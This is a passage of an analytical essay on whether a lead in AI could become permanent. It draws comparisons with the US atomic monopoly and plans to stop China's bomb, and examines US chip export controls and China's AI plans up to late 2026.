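Ding's and Horowitz's cases are also limited because they concern technologies that several countries could get and that took decades to adopt. If one state could keep a much more capable AI to itself, its rivals would have nothing to adopt, however good their engineers were.

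### Could self-improving AI make a short lead permanent?

Mallaby describes a belief that rivals will never catch up with whoever first builds AI able to write its own successor. He thinks this belief is especially strong at Anthropic, but calls it a delusion because people will still hesitate to trust such systems and data centres will take time to build. Those obstacles would do less to slow research inside the laboratory that built the AI, where the lead would grow.

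A follower can stay exactly the same number of months behind and still lose ground. Take the earlier example of a feedback loop, in which AI's research ability doubles in 12 months, then in 9, then in just under 7, and so on. Suppose the follower travels the same path six months later:

| Months since the start | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 times |
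| 28 | 8 | 4.3 | 1.9 times |
| 37 | 32 | 12 | 2.7 times |
| 42 | 128 | 27 | 4.8 times |
| 44 | 512 | 49 | 10 times |

The leader's advantage grows from 1.4 times to ten times even though the catch-up time stays the same. A measured lag can therefore shrink in months while the gap in ability grows. AISI found that open models trailed by 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. If the whole frontier had sped up about twofold, as METR estimates Anthropic has, the more recent lag would equal about 8 to 14 months of progress at the old pace, and the gap in ability would have widened.

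The follower would still catch up soon after the leader hit a limit. For the gap never to close, the follower would have to fall further behind in time as well, which a chip shortage could cause. If every step takes the follower 1.5 times as long as it takes the leader, the follower reaches the first doubling 12 months after the leader and the level of 128 about 27 months after.

Copying would limit that delay. A follower that could reproduce each of the leader's models within six months would never be more than six months behind, however few chips it had for research. The leader could remove this limit only by keeping its best models off the market, guarding the weights, and preventing its researchers from publishing or leaving for a rival. Some of this is already happening with models that are good at hacking. But keeping models off the market is expensive, because AI companies pay for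 their chips partly by selling access to their best models. A company that stopped selling would need a government or very patient investors to replace the income.

Models released so far give no sign that the time lag between the leaders and their followers is growing. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the leaders when its weights came out, and its successor was 64 days behind. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, and that open models are currently 4.4 months behind. If both rates lasted, open models would catch up in about eleven months. These estimates are better evidence that the gap is not growing than that it will close, because Mozilla campaigns for open models and a follower usually slows down as it runs out of things to copy.

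A leader could also use a short lead to make it permanent. If it could disable a rival's data centres within six months, or frighten the rival's government into giving up the contest, the rival would never complete the path in the table. Even a government that is confident of catching up in six months therefore has to consider whether the leader would interfere before then.

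## How did the United States act when it alone had the atomic bomb?

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too but did not know when, much as a government ahead in AI cannot know how long its lead will last. In the bargaining model, the United States was the declining state even though it was ahead, because a Soviet bomb would weaken its position. It therefore had a motive to attack while its monopoly lasted.

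### How long did Americans expect the monopoly to last?

The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, found that American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb ranged from two years to never. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

| Who made the forecast, and when | When they expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| General Groves, September 1945 | 1952 to 1955, at a peacetime pace |
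| Leo Szilard, October 1945 | 1951 |
| General Groves, November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the work was secret |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, 1946 | 1951 |
| Irving Langmuir, 1946 | 1949 |
| CIA, October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| CIA, July 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb. He thought the physics was fairly easy and the industrial work very hard, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. The businessmen who had built his factories encouraged these views. One thought the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to build a plant like the one that separated uranium for the American bomb, according to the online magazine War on the Rocks. Groves also knew, as most forecasters did not, that a trust he ran had gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium.

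Szilard, Bethe and Seitz were physicists from the American bomb project. Many of the project's scientists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them equally capable. Langmuir, a chemist who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, also praised Soviet scientists and estimated that the country would need three years to build a bomb, as Time's *World War III Preview* reported. But in 1948 Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the American bomb, still thought the Soviet Union would not have one "for a long time to come".

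The CIA's forecasts became less accurate as its analysts refined them. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the error to the analysts' belief that the Soviet Union had very little uranium, as prewar geological surveys had suggested. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, several times what the United States made in a year. Only uranium metal production required that much. The analysts calculated that this was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month, decided that the Soviet Union could not have so much ore, and kept their forecast. They repeated it five days before the Soviet test and, as the National Security Archive notes, again about three weeks after it, before President Truman announced the test.

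The short forecasts came closer, but Gordin doesn't think the physicists understood the problem better. The shortages that Groves predicted did slow the Soviet project more than anything else, but he didn't foresee how much Stalin would sacrifice to overcome them. Stalin deprived the civilian economy of resources, took factories from Eastern Europe and sent prospectors across Central Asia. A forecast based on the resources a rival can normally spare will be too long if the rival's government thinks its survival is at stake.

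Forecasters were also vague about what they were predicting. "Five years" could mean five years to a first test, to a stockpile or to a bomber that could reach America, and some people gave the same answer in 1945, 1947 and 1949. Forecasts of AGI are similarly vague. Gordin points out that they are also harder to make, because Americans in 1945 had to watch only one rival build one machine that they already understood.

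Each estimate of how long the American monopoly would last suited a policy. Groves told the Senate that the United States should keep making bombs, at a cost of about $500 million a year, until a workable international policy existed, according to Time's *The Atomic Age Sanctity Security*. That looked safe if the lead would last 15 years. Many scientists wanted international control quickly because they saw little point in guarding a secret that others would soon discover. The Air Force, which would deliver the bombs, favoured short estimates, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, favoured long ones. The officials who planned to contain Soviet power while Western Europe recovered counted on the monopoly lasting for most of the recovery.

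### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines, and send inspectors into every country. No state could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had.

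The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss inspection. His proposal also kept the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

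Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but because of the commitment problem, neither would go first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb project in return for a promise that the United States would give up its bombs. Even if the United States kept that promise, it would still know how to build bombs and could rearm faster than anyone else. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its only advantage over the much larger Soviet army before it could check whether Stalin was cheating.

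Predictions that the monopoly would last many years made it easier for Washington to hold out for its own terms, since a government that expects to stay ahead for a decade loses little by waiting. But a better offer would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he was unlikely to let foreign inspectors travel freely in the Soviet Union.

### Why Truman did not attack

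According to Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000), several senior officers thought the United States should strike first. They reasoned that no defence could stop every bomber, so the only way to avoid an atomic attack was to destroy the enemy's forces before they took off. In December 1947, a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended redefining aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this, marked the relevant paragraphs for Truman and left the decision to him.

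He never adopted the idea. Gentile describes all these proposals as preventive war, although some concerned an enemy about to attack and would count as pre-emption in RAND's terms. The boldest public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. The Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the State Department disowned his remarks. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview and lost his post.

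The United States had too few bombs to be sure of winning a war against the Soviet Union. It had about nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs reported that even an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, as the historian David Holloway recounts. According to Gentile, the committee expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but thought it might strengthen the people's will to fight. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe, the region the United States most wanted to protect.

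Truman also objected on principle. He wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace", and many Americans believed that their country should never strike the first blow. NSC-68, a policy review prepared for Truman in April 1950, concluded that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and would probably not make the Soviet government surrender.

There were both moral and practical reasons against preventive war, so it is hard to know how much either mattered. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand atomic bombs, and President Eisenhower's government also rejected preventive war, which suggests that the earlier shortage of bombs was not the whole explanation. But by then the Soviet Union could retaliate with atomic bombs of its own.

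The mistaken forecasts probably helped keep the peace. The American stockpile was growing, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet bomb before 1950, so officials could expect to be stronger if they waited. If they had believed Langmuir, they might have seen 1948 as their last chance to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

Having the only atomic bombs also gave the United States less influence than its leaders had hoped. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when he had no atomic bombs, and Truman supplied the city by air instead of threatening to use his. A monopoly on a powerful technology therefore does not necessarily give a state a decisive strategic advantage. The atomic monopoly might have done so if the United States had had hundreds of bombs and a correspondingly strong army, but it built a large stockpile only after the monopoly ended.

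### What Soviet spies achieved

The Soviet Union had several agents inside the Manhattan Project. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on a detailed description of the bomb that the United States later dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb closely resembled it. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It could not save much more, because the Soviet project was short of uranium. Some Soviet ore was only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while the best ore under American control was more than half uranium.

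American forecasters made almost no allowance for espionage. Groves knew more about it than most of them but seems to have ignored it, and the CIA assumed that the ore shortage would offset whatever the spies had learned. Even perfect secrecy could not have hidden the most valuable fact, that an atomic bomb would work.

Stealing an AI model could shorten a lead by much more than Fuchs's spying did. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union instructions that its engineers still had to follow, while a model's weights are the finished product. Chips now play a role somewhat like uranium's. But uranium turned out to be quite common once people looked for it, whereas a country that lacks advanced chips has to learn to make them.

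### Plans to stop the Chinese bomb

In the early 1960s the United States faced a similar choice about China, and this time it had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be "intolerable", according to his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct what his government considered:

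- In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests, including sabotage, a blockade, air raids and a small nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called open military force unrealistic, partly because China might retaliate.
- In September Taiwan proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether China would simply shoot down planes carrying 300 to 500 men so far inland.
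- In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for bombing the nuclear sites with conventional weapons. It needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

Kennedy hoped that the Soviet Union, which had quarrelled with China, would help or at least stand aside. American officials discussed an "accidental drop" of a bomb on the Chinese sites, according to *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) on the blog Unredacted. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act himself or accept American action. Khrushchev would not admit to being worried and said that having a bomb would make China more restrained.

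Robert Johnson (1964), a State Department planner, wrote the most careful study of an attack, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*. He concluded that an attack would delay the Chinese programme by four or five years at best. The United States could not be sure of finding every site, and China could rebuild, so Washington might soon have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions. A lasting solution would have meant destroying China's laboratories, which spy planes could not identify, and probably killing its scientists. Johnson also doubted that the bomb would help China much. He expected China to remain cautious, because using a bomb would risk its own destruction.

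Others disagreed. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes a Pentagon forecast that by 1980 a serious conflict with China could kill 100 million Americans. But when President Lyndon Johnson's advisers met on 15 September 1964, they preferred letting China test its bomb to attacking alone and without provocation. Secretary of State Dean Rusk already considered the test inevitable, according to *Memorandum for the Record* (McCone, 1964). Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador again and found that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. Johnson was also running for re-election as the peace candidate. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

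An attack might well have failed. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but it used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they thought was unfinished. A raid on Baotou alone would have missed the Lanzhou plant, which had produced its first suitable uranium in January 1964, three months before Johnson completed his study.

Bundy later dismissed the discussions as mere talk, and nobody knows whether Kennedy would have gone further. Kennedy and Johnson faced much the same Chinese programme, but Kennedy expected it to transform the balance of power, while most officials by late 1964 did not. Because they saw less danger, the risks of an attack were much harder to justify. Governments do sometimes attack, however, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor.

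### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The CIA's analysts misjudged Soviet progress because they measured it by the supply of something they thought the United States controlled. American officials could easily misjudge Chinese AI in the same way by counting only the chips that Washington allows China to buy, especially if smuggling is common or Chinese engineers learn to do more with fewer chips.

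The American government could find out when its nuclear monopoly had ended. In September 1949 its aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test, and Truman announced the news within four weeks of the test. In 1964 analysts needed only four days to learn from the debris that China's bomb had used uranium. Governments would have no such signal that a rival had caught up in AI. A laboratory can finish training a model without anyone outside noticing, and even people with full access to the model might disagree about whether it was AGI.

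Officials could also count bombs and estimate what each would destroy. The Joint Chiefs' committee used such estimates to conclude that an attack on seventy cities would not be enough. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for an AI model, because its effect depends on how many copies run, what people use them for and how the other side responds. Inspectors under the Baruch Plan would have watched mines and reactors, which are easier to distinguish from ordinary businesses than AI data centres are.

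An atomic monopoly was easier to keep than an AI one would be, because the US government had no customers to lose by keeping the bomb secret. Most customers of AI companies are civilians, so an attack on a large data centre could also disrupt many businesses and services not involved in the AI race.

Atomic bombs also did not help anyone invent better bombs. A four-year head start gave the United States a larger stockpile, but it did not make American physicists work faster and faster. If AI speeds up its own development, a government could face a rival with a kind of lead that no nuclear power ever had.

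Finally, in the 1940s only the leader could attack its rival. Stalin had no way to destroy the American bomb factories, so we can learn little from his behaviour about what a follower would do if it could sabotage the leader's project. He raced to build his own bomb, spied and bluffed. In 1947 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret, which might have deterred an American attack. When the Soviet Union had a bomb, it kept quiet, and Gordin thinks it feared provoking an attack before it could build more. A state about to catch up in AI might have the same reason to hide its progress.

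## What does American policy show about Washington's expectations?

American officials often have a reason to exaggerate what AI will do, so their decisions are better evidence of what they expect than their statements. Refusing to sell chips to China costs American companies money, and selling them gives a rival computing power. The government tightened its export controls on AI chips almost every year from 2022 to early 2025, loosened them later in 2025 and tightened them again in November 2026.

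### As large a lead as possible

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the first change at a technology conference in September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had been using a "sliding scale", staying only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. In advanced chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The old policy had rested on confidence in the American lead. Sullivan recalled in *Foreign Affairs* after he left office that Washington used to see China as a copycat a few steps behind and assumed that the lead would last.

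Sullivan argued that better computing enables discoveries in nearly every science and helps armed forces modernize, so a lead in chips brings leads in other fields. He also warned of a competitor ready to spend almost without limit to overtake the United States. He presented AI in the speech only as one of several computing technologies, and did not mention AGI or a point after which nobody could catch up.

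Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips, the computers that contain them and equipment for making them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the controls were meant to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

These decisions suit a long competition in which advantages accumulate. Officials who thought AI would spread whatever they did might have kept the sliding scale, since sales to China paid for American research and kept Chinese customers from turning to Chinese chipmakers. Officials who expected a decisive breakthrough within a few years would also have wanted to protect the laboratories and their models, which the 2022 rules did not cover. Sullivan still seems to expect a long contest. He told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the two countries can compete hard without fighting,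 even after very powerful AI arrives.

### How the chip controls work

A company needs a licence to sell China chips above a certain level of performance, and the US government normally refuses licences for the best ones. The main measure is total processing performance, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each number it handles. The main limit is 4,800. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

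Nvidia twice designed chips to fit the export rules. The 2022 limit covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the result as the H800. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3, the model it built R1 on. In October 2023 the government dropped connection speed as a criterion and added performance relative to chip size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers had been getting chips through other countries.

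Nvidia's next design, the H20, was much less powerful but had fast memory, which made it good at running models trained on other chips. The government's next rules, in December 2024, added controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
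| H800 | 15,800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Stopped in April 2025, allowed again from July |
| H200 | 15,800 | Allowed for approved customers since December 2025 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Never allowed |

### Where they leak

Smugglers buy chips through companies in other countries and ship them on to China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that they had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024. The range is wide because there are no public records of smuggled chips. Its middle estimate of 140,000 would be almost seventy times the number DeepSeek used to train V3.

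Renting chips abroad was easier for Chinese companies and apparently legal. The 2023 rules barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether that covered a data centre in Malaysia that rented its chips to a Chinese company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In January 2025 Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres within a few years. That was as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and much of it was for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and other Chinese companies.

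Chips rented abroad are less useful to China than chips on its own soil, because Washington can cut off access and the Chinese armed forces would hesitate to rely on them. But a Chinese company can train a model on rented chips and bring the weights back to China. If a few years of training could decide the contest, the location of the chips would matter little.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came closer than any other official body to predicting a winner-takes-all race. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies and give AI equipment the highest priority rating for defence orders. The commission defines AGI as AI that at least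 equals people in every cognitive domain and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which many writers would call superintelligence.

The commission reasoned that whoever leads in technologies with a first-mover advantage will tip the balance of power. Commissioner Jacob Helberg made the same argument from history to Reuters (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). Michael Kuiken, who proposed the project, said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that Washington should assume China could surprise it at any time rather than wait for its spies to warn it. That is a reasonable precaution, since the CIA failed to foresee Stalin's bomb.

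This is a weak reason for such a large programme, because it would justify racing for any technology whose progress is hard to see. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* calls the commission's evidence "threadbare", and according to the chapter itself, the United States leads in AI models and China has had mixed success. The commission also did not say how much to spend.

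In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). If its members had expected gradual progress that others could copy, they would have done better to recommend training engineers and adopting AI in factories and the armed forces. Two years later, private companies still build the leading models. The Manhattan Project was secret, whereas China's leaders would learn from a public race to AGI exactly what Washington hoped to gain.

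### The Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, named for the spread of computing power to other countries. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy fairly freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. Most countries were in the third group, and each could buy the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips over three years, or more if they or their companies met extra conditions. The rule also imposed the first export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

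The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule came closer than any other American measure to treating an AI lead as something the country could keep to itself. It would have kept most of the largest data centres in the United States and a few allied countries, and controlled exports of finished models as well as chips. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, told ChinaTalk that the administration was looking ahead and asking how to keep AI leadership at home. If it had expected AI to spread anyway, selling chips to the rule's middle group of countries before Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, could supply them would have made more sense.

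The Trump administration preferred to sell AI chips abroad. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, it said it would not enforce it, and the Commerce Department complained that the rule treated friendly countries as second-class. The administration kept the controls on China. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes new warnings issued at the same time, including one that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law. The administration did not say what would replace the Diffusion Rule, and nothing replaced it for eighteen months.

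### Winning a race without a takeoff

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The introduction says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and reap economic and military benefits. A country can win that kind of race by selling more than its rivals, so the plan calls for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. It also encourages American companies to release open-weight models, which would be self-defeating if the government hoped to keep the best AI to itself. But the plan also proposes tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and ways to check where chips are, so China would still face limits on what it could buy.

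In a post two weeks later, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that predictions of a "rapid take-off" had been wrong (reprinted in full in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). Those who made them had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, the best models were scoring about the same, and companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible during a take-off. He welcomed this because he feared a single company or government having all the power, but added that the situation "could change".

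Sacks's evidence supports his view of spread better than his view of pace. If models stay close together, no company has pulled far ahead, but they might all be improving faster and faster. METR's later finding that Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress counts against his view of pace. His view of spread has held up better, since Chinese models were still only months behind at the end of 2026. But the five companies he counted at the frontier were all American, so competition between them could not show whether China would keep up.

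An official who expected a takeoff within two years would have wanted secure laboratories, closed models and as few chips as possible in Chinese hands. Sacks's expectations support the Action Plan's export drive and also make selling some chips to China seem less dangerous.

### The H20 and H200 sales

The administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell China chips well below the best, so that Chinese developers would become dependent on American technology. The government also demanded 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from China, according to Avaz's *Nvidia dobila dozvolu za prodaju naprednih čipova u Kini*, but Beijing then reportedly told Chinese companies to stop buying. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200 to approved customers, promising this would protect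 national security, create jobs and keep America ahead in AI.

The second decision was much larger, because an H200 scores six to seven times as high as an H20. The dependence that Lutnick's argument relies on also takes years to build, as developers write software for a supplier's chips, but the chips provide computing power immediately.

*No Blackwell Chips for Beijing*, a November 2025 opinion article in The American Conservative, makes a case against selling advanced AI chips to China that rests on expecting rapid progress. Chips that run chatbots today might run "armies of autonomous AI engineers" a year later, so a government should not sell them to an adversary at all. The article also notes a weakness in rules that cover only the best chips. Nvidia had designed a half-size Blackwell at half the price, and Chinese companies could buy two. The H200, an older chip, raises a similar problem.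 If a B200 does two and a half times as much training work, a Chinese company could replace two B200s with five H200s, though these would use more electricity and be harder to connect. Keeping the best chip from China therefore achieves much less if China can buy older ones in large numbers.

In practice, China bought few H200s. According to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*, Trump said in November 2026 that Nvidia had not sold many of the chips, which he called old. The sales therefore did less for Chinese AI than their critics feared. The decision to allow them still shows what risks the administration would accept, because it could not have known that Beijing would discourage buyers.

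### Pax Silica and the rule on rented chips

In December 2025 Helberg, by then an under secretary of state, launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supplies AI needs. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel signed its founding declaration. The State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to apply pressure.

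In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, now including Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration. VOA (2026) reports that they promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect ports, power supplies and computer networks. The signatories do not include Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the best chips, or the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to print them.

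New mines, ports and factories take years to build, so Pax Silica is mainly useful to governments that expect the competition to continue well into the 2030s. A government that expected one country to win by 2028 would care much more about the chips already in data centres.

Within a day or so of the San Francisco announcement, the Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million points of total processing performance. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, which had just signed the declaration against smuggling, also need a licence, as do those to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil.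 American companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt from this second requirement.

The limit is low enough to hinder training. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, which would take 750 chips around five months, and the best models of 2026 need far more. But the limit applies to each data centre, or to several that share their work, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected centres. That would help little in training one large model but would be enough to serve a finished model to many customers.

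The rule also depends on data centres knowing who their customers are, since a Chinese company could rent through an intermediary. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the chip seller has to treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The department's legal authority is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to tell companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and that it had asked Congress for a law giving it authority over such rentals. Congress has not passed the law, so a court might find that the department has exceeded its powers.

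The same rule formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, including its dormant control on model weights, which was Washington's only attempt to control the export of finished models. Its chip controls, however, are now stricter than at any time since Trump returned to office.

### Does "whoever wins" fit the chip sales?

When asked in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, Trump said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Nine days later he told the United Nations that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told AI executives that keeping the lead was the country's top security priority (24 Chasa, *Тръмп*).

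Trump probably meant something looser than permanent control for the winner, since otherwise it is hard to see why he would sell China any useful chips. In the UN speech he called AI potentially "bigger than the industrial revolution, bigger than the internet", according to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*, and days earlier he had suggested that it might make up a quarter of the American economy. The Industrial Revolution and the internet made some countries much richer than others, but both spread. He has also said that losing the race would leave the United States in a very bad position, but not whether it could recover.

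In November Trump said he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once something better had replaced them. This is the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022, and it makes sense if China will always be a few steps behind. But Trump has also called the chip the most powerful weapon in the world, according to Minval Politika's *Трамп назвал самое мощное оружие в мире*. That conflicts with selling it to China, since governments seldom sell even older weapons to their main rival.

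The promise about Blackwells would also give away little if AI advanced very quickly. If the AI Futures Project is right and AI surpasses the best human researchers in 2027, sales in late 2028 or 2029 would come too late to affect who got there first. The H200 decision is harder to reconcile with that forecast, because those chips could have reached China in 2026.

### Trade, lobbying and divided government

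Officials might also have allowed chip sales for reasons unrelated to what they expect of AI, such as trade. Under a truce in November 2025, China suspended its restrictions on rare earths, metals that many American industries need, and Washington eased tariffs. Chips were not part of the deal, but Trump approved H200 sales to China about five weeks later. If he feared losing access to rare earths again, he had good reason to avoid a fight over chips. In May 2026, The Business Times' *Tech rivalry, distrust sap summit hopes for Trump-Xi AI push* said H200s were likely to come up at the Beijing summit.

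Trade explains the rule on rented chips less easily. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, so Washington may have wanted to bargain with it. But Trump does not seem to have given it up. After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips, according to Rediff (2026).

Company lobbying fits the sequence better. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club shortly before the administration dropped its plans to restrict the H20, and he lobbied in Washington the week before Trump allowed the H200. In November 2026 Huang had to resign over a relationship with a woman under government investigation for possible spying and chip smuggling, and the rule on rented chips came out days later. But the scandal also made smuggling a public issue, which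 may explain the rule as much as Nvidia's loss of influence does. Lobbying also had limits, since Nvidia never got permission to sell Blackwells.

The American government is also divided. While the administration was easing controls in the spring of 2026, members of Congress were promoting the MATCH Act, which would further restrict China's access to the semiconductor supply chain. The bipartisan AI Overwatch Act, which would bar Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, reached the final negotiations over the annual defence bill in November. The Commerce Department took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule on rented chips and directed Commerce to issue it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split within the executive branch.

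These explanations make it risky to infer a single American expectation from any one sale. The government's slowness is better evidence of what it expected. In January 2025, analysts were already discussing rented chips in Malaysia. The administration withdrew the rule meant to deal with them that May and left the gap open until November 2026. Lobbying and disagreement can explain the delay, but governments usually overcome such obstacles when they believe their country's survival depends on the next year or two.

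## What does Chinese policy show about Beijing's expectations?

China's leaders might be racing to build the most capable AI first, following close behind the Americans and copying what works, or caring less about the frontier than about getting AI into factories, hospitals and the armed forces. A government that expected the winner to keep a permanent lead would race. The other two strategies make sense only if Beijing expects to be able to obtain the technology later. China's published plans emphasize adoption and domestic chip production most, and describe AGI as something to explore.

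### What the plans promise

The main official text on AI is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or AI Plus, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August. Its targets are for how widely people use AI. Smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, should reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan doesn't define that rate, so officials could probably meet much of the target by counting new smartphones. The plan sets no target for how capable Chinese models should be, and it doesn't mention AGI.

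AI Plus covers adoption in detail, from crop breeding to care of the elderly, and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects. A later plan for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, published in translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls for 1,000 companies to serve as examples to the rest.

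In March 2026 China's legislature passed a five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Martin Chorzempa, an economist, counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the plan of 2021, in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum run from Stanford University. The plan commits the state much more firmly to some goals than to others, as the wording of EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation, makes clear:

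| Goal | What the state will do |
|---|---|
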